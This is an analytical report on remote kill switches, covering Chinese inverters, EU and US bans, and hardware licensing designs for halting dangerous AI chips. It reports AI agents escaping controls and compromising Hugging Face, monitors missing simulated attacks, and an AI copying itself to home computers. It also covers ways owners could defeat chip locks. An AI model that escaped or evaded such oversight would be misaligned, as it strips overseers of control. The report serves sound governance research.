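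Such a law works only if the owner can find every connection. A hidden cellular radio would bypass both Lithuania's rule and Ruter's barrier, so the right policy depends heavily on whether the 2025 Reuters report is true. Governments can leave Chinese hardware in place and control its connections if the radios are rare or harmless, but the safer course is to stop buying the hardware if they are common and deliberate.

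The European Commission has moved towards the second course without settling that question. In April 2026 it decided that EU funds, including loans from the European Investment Bank, could no longer support energy projects with inverters from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. China is the only major supplier among them. pv Europe's *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending* reports that the ban also covers companies owned or controlled from those countries, so a Chinese vendor presumably cannot avoid it by opening a factory in Europe. The ban extends to projects in neighbouring regions, such as the Western Balkans, that connect to the European grid. A Commission representative justified the decision by warning of "a remote shutdown of Member States' networks leading to countrywide blackouts", according to Agence Europe.

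China's commerce ministry protested on 8 May that the restrictions could harm trade, supply chains and Europe's move to clean energy. The industry group SolarPower Europe also objected that the Commission had published no written justification and had neither consulted the industry nor assessed the effects, according to TaiyangNews' *SolarPower Europe Seeks Clarity On EU Inverter Funding Ban*.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a broader power in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let it designate a country as a cybersecurity concern if the country poses "serious and structural" non-technical risks, as Mondaq puts it. Companies that such a country controls would automatically count as high-risk suppliers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Commission could then restrict or ban their products in 18 sectors, including energy and transport.

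American measures go further. The defence act of December 2025 bars the use of its funds to buy inverters from China and several other countries. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve devices that use radio frequencies before anyone can sell them, stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026) calls this much harsher than the EU's decision, because it applies to inverters from every foreign country. Steptoe, another law firm, explains that the Commission's decision can block the import or sale of new models.

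The Commerce Department had already adopted a rule in January 2025 on connected vehicles, which exchange data with outside networks. It bars passenger cars with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain communications hardware from model year 2030. The bans apply if the supplier has a sufficient link to either country, even if officials have found no fault in the car. The rule does not cover heavy vehicles, so an American city could still buy a bus like the one Ruter tested.

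### A cheap change of supplier

European buyers who distrust Chinese inverters, such as Huawei's, can turn to other suppliers, whereas TSMC has no alternative to ASML. European factories could make about 95 GW of inverters in 2025, slightly more than the continent's demand of about 90 GW, although they do not always make the models that installers want, and retooling takes time.

The IEA calculates that inverters for large solar farms cost about $13 more per kilowatt in the main EU markets than in China, a premium of around 75%. A whole solar farm costs about $760 per kilowatt, so the premium adds less than 2% to the total. Households would pay 3–4% more for the most common type of system and around 20% more for one with microinverters, which are small units attached to individual panels.

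The low cost of the restrictions makes them easier to defend as insurance. It also makes them attractive to people who want to protect European manufacturers, which have spare capacity and are undercut by Chinese competitors. Hobhouse, who favours a "made in Europe" policy for inverters in sensitive places, concedes that some of the concern verges on protectionism and that European inverters share some of the weaknesses of Chinese ones, such as reliance on cloud servers. An attacker who broke into a German manufacturer's servers could also switch off many rooftop solar systems.

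Few buyers have moved away from Chinese inverters without government pressure. The German solar company 1Komma5 avoids Huawei's inverters, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Florida's largest utility was trying to use fewer Chinese ones. But Huawei and its Chinese rival Sungrow account for an estimated 55% of inverter shipments worldwide. A survey by Strider Technologies, a firm that sells intelligence on companies' ties to the Chinese government, found that more than 85% of the American utilities questioned used inverters from companies with such ties, as reported in the Washington Post by Halper and Nakashima (2025).

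### The standard that China applied to Nvidia

China's regulator summoned Nvidia simply because a technology could disable chips and a rival government might use it. The EU's funding ban is based on much the same reasoning. DW knows of no case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid, and the Commission has not accused any vendor of planning to.

Western governments have a stronger case that Chinese vendors can disable their products remotely than China had against Nvidia. Deye's inverters stopped working, Ruter found that Yutong had access to the power supply in its buses, and inverter makers openly offer remote maintenance.

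They also have some evidence about the Chinese state's intentions, though not about its companies'. According to USCC, the Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon has been inside American power systems since at least 2021, mapping weak points and preparing for possible disruption. USCC adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Chinese officials tacitly acknowledged the campaign at a secret meeting in December 2024. The hackers did not need a vendor's help to break in. But a government that prepares to disrupt a rival's grid might well ask a vendor for access, and Hobhouse notes that Chinese law requires manufacturers to share product information with the state.

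A Chinese official could make a similar argument about the United States, citing the proposed boot locks, the hidden trackers and the export bans. These do not prove that Nvidia would disable an H20, just as Volt Typhoon does not prove that Huawei would switch off solar inverters on Dutch roofs. But each government has reason to distrust the other, and treats the other's vendors as extensions of the state.

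The restrictions are better evidence of how sincere the fear is. A government afraid of a shutdown should worry most about the equipment already connected to its grid. Lithuania ordered owners to retrofit existing installations and left the market open to Chinese hardware, as one would expect if remote access were its real concern. The American ban, by contrast, covers new models, including those from allies, and leaves Chinese inverters already in use running. That fits a wish to build up American manufacturing at least as well as a fear of China. The EU's funding ban lies between the two. It targets countries that European governments have some reason to fear, but leaves more than 200 GW of existing capacity alone. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that it affects nearly 14% of EU solar demand through 2030.

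This standard leaves a vendor with almost no way to show that it can be trusted. If Yutong gave Ruter its source code and let the operator approve every update, a bus buyer would have good reason to be satisfied. But the proposed Cybersecurity Act focuses on non-technical risk, so Huawei could pass every inspection and still be a high-risk supplier because of where it is based. Nvidia has the same problem in Beijing. Companies in that position have little commercial reason to pay for inspections, even though their customers would learn from them whether the hidden radios exist.

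## Proposed off-switches for AI chips

Nvidia and Yutong have denied that anyone can remotely disable their products. Some AI safety researchers want the most powerful AI chips to have a remote off-switch, as long as buyers know about it and no single company or country controls it. Governments could then halt AI systems that had become too dangerous to leave running. Nobody is known to have sold an AI chip with such a switch, but engineers have designed several and begun to test parts of them.

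### Why chips, and why a switch

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue that governments should build the means for a coordinated halt before they need one. They fear AI systems that escape human control, terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons, an arms race that ends in war, and a small group that uses AI to seize lasting power.

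The proposals treat chips as the main point of control because the other ingredients of AI spread too easily. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it, and researchers can publish an algorithm quickly. But training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of power and come from very few factories. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants that could make chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. A handful of governments could therefore get an off-switch into nearly every new AI chip.

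The case for putting an off-switch inside the chip is narrower. Petrie concedes that the most straightforward way to govern data centres is to control them physically. A government that wants to stop a data centre on its own territory can have the power cut the same day. An off-switch would help with chips that are held by smugglers or are beyond the reach of inspectors and courts. It would also help if several governments agreed to shut down their data centres together but did not trust one another to do it.

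AI companies can halt their own systems much faster than most proposed off-switches for chips, which would take days. After OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI overhauled its emergency response. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Off-switches for chips would matter if a company's own controls failed or if the company chose not to use them.

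Nvidia is the best-known opponent of off-switches, but not the only one. The chip analyst Nathan Brookwood said in Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* that the industry would not welcome any security feature that affects AI performance. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly calibrated chip controls could erode foreign trust in American technology. Even some engineers who favour hardware controls dislike a complete shutdown. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that it would stop harmless work along with dangerous work and create a single point of failure, an objection Nvidia also makes.

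Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that governments would need far more invasive powers if they waited until dangerous systems were already in use.

### A licence, step by step

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers gave an early outline of the idea in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every data-centre AI chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as companies renew product keys for software.

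The report said that none of this needs secret monitoring or backdoors. But it appears to be the report that Chinese state media used against the H20 the following year, so it helped feed suspicion of a hidden off-switch even though it had proposed an openly disclosed one.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the outline into a procedure that relies on numbered licences, where the 2025 design uses random numbers:

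1. The owner sends the regulator the identity number of each chip. The regulator may also ask who will use the chip, where and for what.
2. If it approves, the regulator writes a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. It signs the file with its private key.
3. When the chip starts up, or runs out of allowance, it looks in its memory for a licence. It checks that the file is for this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
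4. If everything is in order, the chip records the licence number so that nobody can use the file twice, and runs until the allowance is spent. If it then finds no other licence, it shows an error message and stops computing.

Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver the licences from their own servers.

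But the regulator's public key is stored in the firmware, so the vendor, which signs the firmware, could replace the key or remove the check. A buyer would have to trust both the regulator and the vendor. Petrie's 2025 design removes this weakness by fixing the public key permanently in the circuit. Nobody can then replace it if someone steals the matching private key, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

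### Thirty days or seven

Petrie's licences count work, but days are easier to follow. Suppose that a country has 100,000 AI chips, each licence lasts 30 days, and the expiry dates fall evenly through the month. About 3,300 licences run out each day. If the regulator stops renewing them,

share of chips stopped after *t* days = *t* ÷ 30.

After 7 days that comes to 7 ÷ 30, or 23%, and after 30 days every chip has stopped.

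The average understates how long important work could continue, because an owner can move it to the chips with the most time left. A laboratory that owned the whole fleet and needed only 20,000 chips for a dangerous training run could keep going until day 24. The regulator could prevent this by making all licences expire on the same date, but it might then have to wait almost a month for that date.

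Shorter licences would stop the fleet sooner:

| Licence length | Stopped after 1 day | Stopped after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 3% | 23% |
| **7 days** | 14% | 100% |
| **1 day** | 100% | 100% |

The same figures apply to an accidental outage. If the licensing office's servers failed for a week, 23% of law-abiding owners' chips would stop working under 30-day licences, and all of them would under 7-day licences.

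Early renewal would protect owners from a short failure. If they renew when 10 days remain, and the new licence runs for 30 days from that date, every chip always has between 10 and 30 days left, so a week-long failure would not stop any of them. But a deliberate halt would also have no effect for 10 days, and half the chips would still be running on day 20. **A licensing system cannot tolerate long failures and also stop chips quickly**, because in both cases the chip receives no new licence.

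Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Blackouts are also a danger because, in the 2025 design, a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power. A data centre that lost power while the licensing office was down could not restart until the office recovered.

### Many small locks or one guard

The 2025 design differs from the earlier one mainly in where it puts the lock. Petrie would scatter thousands of "security blocks" across each chip, each controlling a small but essential operation, such as routing data from one part to another. If any of these operations failed, the chip's results would be wrong. An intruder usually needs only one attack that works, but here they would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

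Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or just 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. But the licensing office would have much more work, because every block needs its own licence. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with a thousand blocks each renew their licences twice a day, which requires two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not review each one, so software would have to decide using rules that officials had written beforehand.

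In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) prefer a single strong safeguard. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would handle everything entering or leaving the chip. The second processor could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders without revealing the model, such as that training took less than a certain amount of computing. It could also enforce rules, such as a government licence requirement for very large training runs only, so a halt would not have to stop other work.

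The guard can monitor the chip's computations but can't determine their purpose. A program that searches for security flaws looks the same whether the user intends to fix or exploit them. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guard would slow the chip by handling all its traffic.

Ma and Forzani propose slowing a chip instead of stopping it, by restricting its access to its own memory. They tested this on a simulated Nvidia A100 running typical language-model work. Shrinking the cache, the fast memory that the processor's cores share, cut the speed at which the chip read a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected how fast it wrote an answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed the writing but hardly affected the reading. An official who was unsure how dangerous a system was could slow it while others investigated. But a slowed system can still do harm, and an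 owner with spare chips could use them to recover some of the lost speed.

### Sharing the signing key

Whoever holds the signing key decides whose chips run. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 proposal for governing AI agents, suggests dividing the key among a group of representatives and requiring a certain number of them to sign (*Resourced Authority* (2026)). Dividing it among governments instead would be the most direct way to address buyers' fear that Washington alone could cut them off.

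How well it works depends on the number of signatures. If *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* of them, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop a chip, and a thief needs *k* stolen keys to forge a licence. With five governments:

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip | Stolen keys that forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| **1 of 5** | 5 | 1 |
| **3 of 5** | 3 | 3 |
| **5 of 5** | 1 | 5 |

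Requiring only one of the five governments to sign protects buyers best, because no government can cut them off by itself. It is also the least useful rule for a halt, because any government can keep its own laboratories running through an emergency and a thief has to steal only one key. If all five must sign, a reckless government cannot license itself, but any one of the five can shut down everyone else.

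Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry that a government could secretly bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign the approvals that other countries' chips need. They suggest requiring every major power to approve new rules, but letting fewer of them extend the existing rules if talks break down. But a government could then agree to stricter rules in public and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

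Shared keys also do little to help countries that hold none. A buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would have to worry about five governments instead of one, and if three of them were close allies, those three might easily agree to refuse together. Ansari classes shared control of large training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and it is unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer.

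### Openness, inspection, law and notice

Publishing the design would help buyers who suspect that a chip contains undisclosed functions. Petrie and colleagues want the guard's hardware and software to be fully open. Outsiders could then confirm that a licence can stop the chip but cannot, for instance, copy a customer's data. They might still miss a subtle flaw planted on purpose. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way.

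One proposal is for rival countries to design the parts together and justify every choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate, each could supply its own guard processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. But this would give each side a kill switch, since it could lock the chip by making its own processor disagree.

Buyers would also want independent inspectors, because a factory might not follow the published plans. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, inspectors who opened 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), provided that they could recognise the alteration. Anyone hoping to disable a whole country's AI would have to alter far more than 1% of its chips, so sampling is well suited to detecting such an attempt. It does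 not protect against firmware installed after the inspection.

A law could limit the grounds for withholding licences, for example to cases where an independent panel finds a danger to many lives. That would address the fear that a government might switch off chips to win a tariff dispute. But lawmakers can change the law, and a foreign buyer may be unable to challenge its misuse. Such a law would also be hard to write. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists when to press an off-switch among the questions researchers still need to answer.

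Petrie and colleagues propose a technical version of the same protection and compare it to a bill of rights. The chip would always allow certain work without a licence, such as running an approved model or computing in a cluster too small to be dangerous. A government could not remove this protection later by passing a law, and for the same reason nobody could reliably close a loophole in it.

Any licence gives the owner some notice, because the owner can see how much allowance is left. A law could also require written reasons and time to appeal. An honest company would then have less reason to fear a sudden shutdown of its data centre and could move urgent work elsewhere, but a reckless one could use the delay to finish its training run or copy its model to unlicensed chips. Buyers know that governments would be tempted to skip the notice in an emergency.

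Aarne and Petrie also consider chips without an off-switch. These would prove what their owners had used them for, and governments would respond to cheating by other means. They think an agreement based on these chips, if it dealt with the dangers, would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforce. If one side cheated, the other could abandon the limits immediately, so cheating would gain less. The agreement would also give governments no new power over anyone's chips. But it would not stop someone from using a stolen chip or an owner from ignoring its government, and an off-switch is most useful in those cases.

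### What a switch would miss

CNAS estimated that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure hardware for off-switches, and buyers would then take years to replace their old chips, which don't have them. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch starting tomorrow, chips without one would provide half of the total after 10 months and a sixteenth after 40. But that sixteenth would still come from all the chips in use today, which together can train today's best models many times over. A firmware update could add an off-switch to some of these chips sooner, but with weaker protection.

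A country that makes its own AI chips can leave out the off-switch, which may attract customers. Petrie and colleagues expect their proposed guard to govern only the models that need the most computing power, because determined groups will always find some chips outside the system.

Owners can also attack the off-switch itself, since they have the chip and as much time as they like. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually meant to resist a rich attacker with physical access to the chip. Petrie's 2025 design is mainly intended to defeat a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, with resistance to a government as a more ambitious goal. Ansari would settle for chips that clearly show when someone has tampered with them, as international inspectors do with nuclear equipment. But inspectors would have to visit the chips to check, and off-switches matter most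 in places closed to inspectors.

A stolen signing key would do less damage than Nvidia's warnings about hackers suggest. The thief could license any chip that trusted the key, which would defeat the lock's purpose, but could not use the key to stop anyone else's chips.

The proposals mostly cover data-centre chips, so the GPU inside a hospital's CT scanner would keep working. But a hospital that sends its scans to a cloud service for analysis could lose that service partway through a halt. Exempting hospitals would help, but an AI laboratory might then disguise its work as medical. A better option might be for the guard processor to let approved medical programs run without a licence, though somebody would have to approve them before the emergency.

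A switch also can't help if nobody notices the danger in time. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model with 40 simulated attacks, the monitors missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that by the time someone notices, the harmful activity may involve several systems, or other people may already have acted on what the AI produced.

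Barnett and colleagues consider an AI that has copied itself onto home computers. Licences on data-centre chips would not affect it. They suggest research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, but admit that stopping such an AI may not be feasible.

### What engineers have built

By late 2026, the parts of an off-switch existed separately. Nvidia's H100 already checks the signature on its firmware. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, a scheme called Intel On Demand. Ansari compares this scheme to a design from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

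The published work closest to a working switch is by Joseph Forzani, one of the engineers behind the throttling study. For an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), Forzani wrote the circuit for one and tested it in the design code of two small GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A trusted monitor sends a 64-byte message, and the circuit disables or slows the GPU after checking that the message is genuine and has not been sent before. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second on a modern chip, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

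An owner could block such a message. Forzani also tried hiding the command in ordinary sentences that the AI model would process, so that neither the model nor its owner could easily filter it out. These sentences were still detectable. An undetectable version would be more reliable in an emergency, but it would also be the kind of secret command that Chinese officials suspect Nvidia's chips respond to.

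Petrie and an engineer, Peter Drotos, have released code for the security blocks, according to the reference list in Ma and Forzani's paper. The paper's own results come from a simulator. Nobody has reported building any of these locks into a commercial AI chip or testing one on a fleet of chips. Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, lists built-in off-switches as plausible but still lacking a working prototype. Forzani's thesis, which appeared a few days later, is a small step toward one.

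Technical difficulty does not fully explain the slow progress. In 2024 Petrie thought a simple firmware lock could reach existing chips within a year, but more than two years later no chipmaker has announced one. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the main obstacle is persuading companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to take part before a law requires it. CNAS had suggested letting companies that built in the security features sell to foreign customers they would otherwise lose. But when Washington let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, it asked for a share of the proceeds, and Nvidia did not have to offer a lock.

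## What lost trust costs and when it cancels the leverage

No chipmaker has offered an AI chip with an off-switch, and fear of losing customers is one likely reason. The fear rests on a short argument:

1. A power to disable hardware gives its holder leverage over the people who use it.
2. Buyers find out about the power.
3. They will pay something to be free of it.
4. They can get similar hardware elsewhere.
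5. So they leave, and the holder has less hardware to switch off and less leverage.

If only a few buyers leave, the holder still comes out ahead, so the argument depends on how many go and how soon.

### The newspaper and the printing press

Economists call the buyer's fear the hold-up problem. It arises when somebody makes an investment that is worth much less outside one business relationship, because the other side can then demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give an invented example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it another $4,000. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can now claim that business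 is bad and push the price down to just above $3,500, and the owner will have to accept a loss of nearly $2,000 a day.

The owner can also demand better terms from the publisher by threatening to remove the press. Removing it would break the contract, but the publisher can't wait for a court ruling before printing the next edition. A vendor with a kill switch can threaten its customers in the same way.

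The publisher pays for this risk even if the owner never makes the threat. It may keep a standby press, hold larger stocks, avoid equipment that ties it to one supplier, or buy its own press. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, since a book can come out a little late. By the same reasoning, buyers should be most eager to escape a vendor's power over hardware whose shutdown would cause damage within hours, such as the inverters on a power grid.

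Governments face the same problem. Carnegie (2014) argues in *States Held Hostage* that a state may pass up a productive investment because it would help another state extract political concessions. China's support for its own chipmakers resembles a newspaper's decision to buy a press so that it doesn't have to depend on a printer.

### Where the argument can fail

A switch gives leverage only to someone who can order its use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, study the power that governments gain from networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). To do either, it also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States could make its internet companies hand over data, but had no legal means of making them exclude other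 countries. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, but could use it against a country only when all the member states agreed. ASML's reported switch would be worth less to the Dutch government if no law let a minister order its use.

Buyers can also leave a vendor because they suspect a switch that does not exist. Nvidia lost trust in China this way, and a vendor in that position faces the distrust that a disabling power causes without gaining the leverage. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that the truth is usually easier to prove than a falsehood, because a healthy person can call on a doctor and a business can show its audited books. An honest chip vendor has no such proof to offer, since nobody can yet certify that a chip contains no hidden switch.

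How much buyers value independence depends on who makes the decision. A company mostly wants good, cheap hardware and counts only its own losses if the hardware stops. Its government has to consider the whole economy, so it may forbid a purchase that the company would make. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how countries defend themselves against a dominant power that threatens to cut off supplies. In the model, governments go too far because each ignores the harm that its own withdrawal does to everyone else who benefits from a large shared system.

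Substitutes vary most from one market to another. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper about Hungary's battery industry, explains that a foreign power holds a chokepoint only where supply runs through a single route that it controls. Buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers, though they lose some efficiency. Oil has so many sellers that no state controls the market, but only one company sells EUV machines. A dominant supplier's size often makes it cheap, while its rivals are too small to be good substitutes. Each buyer that switches to a rival therefore makes that rival a little better for the next buyer, so departures could be slow at first and then speed up.

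### How many buyers a vendor can afford to lose

A small model shows how these conditions combine. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that a vendor supplies a share *s* of the hardware in some country, that a command to stop works with probability *p*, and that a fraction *d* of the vendor's buyers leaves because of the switch. The switch would then stop this share of the country's hardware:

*s*(1 − *d*)*p*

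A vendor without a switch keeps those buyers and can still withdraw its engineers, parts and software. Suppose that this alone would stop a share *sq*, where *q* is the fraction of the vendor's machines that cannot run without support. The switch adds leverage only while *s*(1 − *d*)*p* is greater than *sq*, which simplifies to

*d* < 1 − *q*/*p*.

The vendor's initial market share doesn't affect the break-even point. With *p* = 0.9, the vendor can lose up to 67% of its buyers before the switch becomes a net loss if *q* = 0.3, but only 11% if *q* = 0.8. The table assumes that the vendor starts with 80% of the market.

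| Buyers who leave | Hardware the switch would stop | Better than withdrawing service if *q* = 0.3 (stops 24%)? | Better if *q* = 0.8 (stops 64%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| **10%** | 65% | Yes | Barely |
| **30%** | 50% | Yes | No |
| **50%** | 36% | Yes | No |
| **70%** | 22% | No | No |

A vendor whose machines need constant attention therefore gains least from a switch, and losing a few customers can cancel the gain. But *q* depends on how long the holder can wait. For a machine that needs new parts every few weeks, *q* is close to zero on the first day and may be close to one after a year. The switch that ASML reportedly has would therefore add the most leverage in the first days of an invasion.

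The model slightly understates the switch's value, because a vendor can also withhold service from machines that ignore the command. If the two methods fail independently, the limits rise from 67% to 68% and from 11% to 18%. But the model also overstates the switch's value by counting only hardware, when a vendor that lost 10% of its customers would probably care more about the lost revenue.

### Why halting AI is harder

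A government that threatens another country with a remote shutdown cares mainly about how much hardware would stop, since almost any economy would suffer from losing 65% of its computing. The hardware left running may matter more to someone trying to halt dangerous AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has 10 million AI chips and that a dangerous training run needs 100,000. With 10% of buyers gone, the switch in the table would stop about 6.5 million chips, leaving 3.5 million, enough for 35 such runs. Preventing even one run would require stopping more than 99% of all chips. Even if every chip had a switch that worked 99.5% of the time, enough chips for a run would stay on once just over 0.5% of them had been replaced with chips from a vendor without switches.

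Clayton and colleagues find a similar effect in ordinary coercion. They calculate that a dominant power loses a great deal when its control of a vital input falls from 95% to 85%, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized country a workable alternative. An AI laboratory needs a far smaller supply than a country does.

Buyers who would ignore an emergency halt are also probably more likely to leave than others. A laboratory that plans to ignore one has a strong incentive to buy chips without a switch, while a bank that runs a chatbot has little reason to fear a halt.

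A partial halt can still be useful. If the danger comes from a known system in a known data centre, chips elsewhere may not matter, at least until someone copies the system to them. The chips left running might also belong to thousands of owners who could not easily pool them, so a halt could delay a large training run even if it did not prevent it.

Governments could keep most buyers from leaving by requiring every chipmaker to include the switch, but that would require China's agreement. If American vendors adopted switches first and frightened buyers turned to a Chinese rival, the rival would gain business that depended on selling chips without them. An early switch could therefore make a later worldwide agreement harder to reach.

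### Promising not to use it

A holder can try to keep both its power and its customers by limiting when it may use the power. Schelling wrote in 1956 that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a dominant country gains power by committing itself to less coercion, because other countries then stop paying for substitutes. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as such commitment devices.

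Without such commitments, some buyers choose general-purpose equipment over specialised equipment, some make the product themselves, and some deals never take place, as the economist Oliver Williamson explained in his Nobel lecture (Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*). The remedies include disclosure, audits, private ways of settling disputes, and hostages, meaning something valuable that one side would lose by breaking its word. A chip vendor could, for example, leave a large deposit with a foreign bank and forfeit it if it ever disabled a customer's hardware. Around 1750 BC, rulers in Mesopotamia backed their treaties by calling down curses on themselves if they broke them.

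Schelling's essay shows a weakness in the deposit. A house buyer who wants to seem unable to pay more than $16,000 could bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more. The seller might then pay the third party to cancel the bet. A government that wanted chips switched off could also compensate the vendor for losing its deposit, so the deposit would have to be more than the government was willing to pay.

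The holder of a disabling power has to convince invaders that it would use the power while assuring ordinary customers that it won't use it against them. TSMC has little to fear from ASML's reported switch, which is meant for use against an invader, but Chinese buyers of American chips could be targets themselves. Carnegie argues that international institutions most benefit pairs of states that find cooperation hardest. If so, a treaty on disabling powers would be most valuable between the United States and China, though also hardest to negotiate.

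### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, an encryption chip that would protect telephone calls from everyone except the American government, which would hold copies of the keys. USACM (1994), a policy report from a society of computing professionals, quotes the White House calling the scheme "voluntary". Clipper shows how buyers respond when a government openly builds a power for itself into a product, although the chip could not disable anything.

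The scheme relied on key escrow, which means depositing a copy of a secret key with somebody else in case it is needed later. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Two telephones agree on a secret session key, which encrypts the call.
2. Each chip encrypts a copy of that key with its own unit key. It adds its serial number and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors, and encrypts the package with a key common to all Clipper chips.
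3. The chip sends the 128-bit package along with the call. The receiving chip will not decrypt the call until it has checked the package.
4. An agency with permission to tap the line opens the package, reads the serial number and asks two escrow agencies for their halves of that chip's unit key. It combines the halves, recovers the session key and decrypts the call.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw while testing a related card that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the package really contained the session key. It relied on a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try made-up packages until a chip accepted one, after about 65,536 attempts. The call would then have Clipper's full encryption, but the package would be useless to the government. NIST (1994), the American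 standards agency, replied that Clipper had still met its basic design objective.

Few people used the Clipper chip. According to Blaze, only AT&T built a full product around it, a device that encrypted calls on an ordinary telephone and cost more than $1,000. AT&T had announced a version without key escrow in 1992, but the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant quantity. The government had abandoned the scheme by 1998.

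The flaw Blaze found is a poor explanation for the lack of interest, because it let customers shut the government out. Distrust of the government was surely part of the reason. Critics asked why anyone should let it hold their keys, and splitting each key between two agencies did not satisfy them. But Clipper also needed expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software, and it used a secret cipher that outsiders could not examine. Americans were free to use other encryption. Clipper is therefore good evidence that buyers will avoid hardware that gives outsiders a disclosed power over it when alternatives are easy to get, but it can't show what they would do if the alternatives were much worse.

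### Forecasts after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much data the American government was collecting from technology companies. Under one programme, PRISM, the government could compel companies to hand over foreigners' records. Foreign customers disliked this power, and analysts tried to estimate how many would leave.

ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, forecast that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in revenue by 2016. Daniel Castro, who wrote the report, expected foreign rivals to "ruthlessly exploit this perceived weakness". The higher figure was based on American providers losing 20% of their potential foreign revenue, which is similar to setting *d* to 0.2 in the model. *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, by the consultancy Forrester, put the possible loss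 at up to $180 billion, or a quarter of the revenue of all IT service providers, but only if buyers feared spying more than they valued the cloud. In 2015 ITIF said the losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion but gave no new total (Fortune, 2015).

But European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70%. The European companies more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion.

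The forecasts could still have been right, because these figures start four years after the leak and nobody knows how much American companies would have sold without it. The companies may have lost some cautious customers and gained many more who wanted the best service. But if distrust reduced their European business by a fifth, other advantages more than offset the loss.

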